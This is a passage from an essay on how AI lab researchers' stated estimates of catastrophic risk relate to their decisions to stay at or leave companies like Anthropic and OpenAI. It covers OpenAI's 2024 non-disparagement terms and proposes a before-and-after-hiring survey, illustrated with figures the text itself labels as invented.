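Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that no such plan was clearly on the way.

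This is a strong statement against interest, because Hubinger is responsible for the work and spoke two months before his company sold shares to the public. It also makes simple denial an unlikely explanation for why he stays. His estimate is no more optimistic than those of well-known outsiders. Hinton, who left Google in 2023, told the BBC that same week that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

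Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree about the danger but disagree about how a person should respond to it. In the break-even calculation, the overall probability of catastrophe cancels out, so two people can both put it above 10% and reach opposite conclusions about Anthropic. Neither man has published an estimate of how much the company helps or how much it speeds up its rivals.

Coxon's decision cost him money. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, and he has pledged to donate his equity, presumably the part he had already earned. He must have reached his harsh judgment of the company while he still had a financial reason to avoid it.

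### OpenAI's exit terms in 2024

Most people who leave a laboratory say nothing in public, and for years some had a contractual reason. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused or later broke the promise could lose their vested shares. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed.

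Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. He also said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company dropped the terms and told former employees it would not enforce them. The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies not to use such agreements to silence people who worry about risks.

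Piper's report appeared during a wave of departures. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign the agreement, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

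They drew different lessons. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he still worked when he signed the 2026 statement, so he had apparently lost faith in one laboratory but still believed that a laboratory could help. His livelihood depends on Anthropic. Kokotajlo went on to lead the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose numbers Gan used, and his reputation now depends partly on his warnings.

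Penalizing former staff for criticism distorts what outsiders hear from them. In a hypothetical case, 100 people leave a company and 40 of them think it does harm. Of those 40, 35 stay quiet because they fear losing their shares, while 20 of the 60 satisfied leavers speak freely. Outsiders hear from 5 critics and 20 supporters and conclude that 20% of leavers think the company does harm, when 40% do.

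Removing the penalty doesn't make the public record representative, because newspapers have little interest in researchers who leave happily for family reasons. The number of resignation letters that make the news is a poor measure of opinion, whether favorable or critical.

### Why leavers and stayers are hard to compare

People who have lost confidence in a company are more likely to quit it, so departing researchers will tend to be more pessimistic than their colleagues even if the colleagues are right. Their testimony shows that an informed person can come to think the work irresponsible, but not how many would think so if they judged impartially.

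Staff who stay may also know more than those who leave, because they learn about new safety methods firsthand. Hubinger sees the results of Anthropic's alignment research directly, whereas Coxon's job was to help make models more capable. But Hubinger's inside knowledge led him to say that there was no plan, so it has not obviously made him more hopeful.

Hardly anyone has recorded what these people thought before the laboratories hired them, which is the bigger gap. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic before he gave up on both. His doubts seem to have grown, but he might have had serious reservations on his first day. Similarly, when one of the researchers Sun interviewed says that being at the frontier is the best way to influence AI, she may have joined because she believed it or come to believe it after joining.

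### A survey before and after hiring

Researchers could separate these possibilities by surveying people when they apply to a frontier laboratory and every year afterwards. They would ask everyone how likely it is that the world is better off with the company than without it. The survey would need to follow recruits who stay, recruits who leave, people who turn down an offer, and people the company narrowly rejects.

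The last group matters most, because these applicants wanted the job and were almost good enough to get it. Their later answers give the best available idea of what the recruits would have thought without the job. The results might look like this, with invented figures for a company that hires 100 people:

| Group | Average answer when applying | Average answer two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Hired and stayed (80 people) | 70% | 75% |
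| Hired and left (20 people) | 50% | 45% |
| All 100 recruits | 66% | 69% |
| Narrowly rejected | 66% | 66% |
| Declined an offer | 50% | 50% |

Before anyone had earned a share, recruits were already 16 points more optimistic than people who declined, which is a selection effect. Two years later, a survey of current staff alone would give an average of 75%, nine points above the recruits' average when they applied. Six of those points are there only because the doubters have left. Including those who left, the recruits' average has risen by just three points, and the job probably caused that rise, since the opinion of rejected applicants has not changed.

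Even this rise may not come from motivated reasoning, because people learn things at work. To tell the two apart, the researchers could add questions whose answers will later be known, such as how soon a rival will match the company's best model or whether other companies will adopt one of its safety practices. Learning should make people's answers more accurate, whether or not the truth favors the company, while a wish to think well of their employer should produce errors in its favor.

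Researchers could also use differences in share price to test whether employees' financial stakes affect their optimism about AI. Two people who do the same work but joined a year apart may hold stakes of very different value, although they see much the same evidence. If those with larger stakes were more optimistic, despite having started with similar views, better information would not explain the pattern well. Researchers would need the companies' help to survey applicants before they join, and would have to keep the answers from employers, because worried employees might otherwise pretend to be optimistic.
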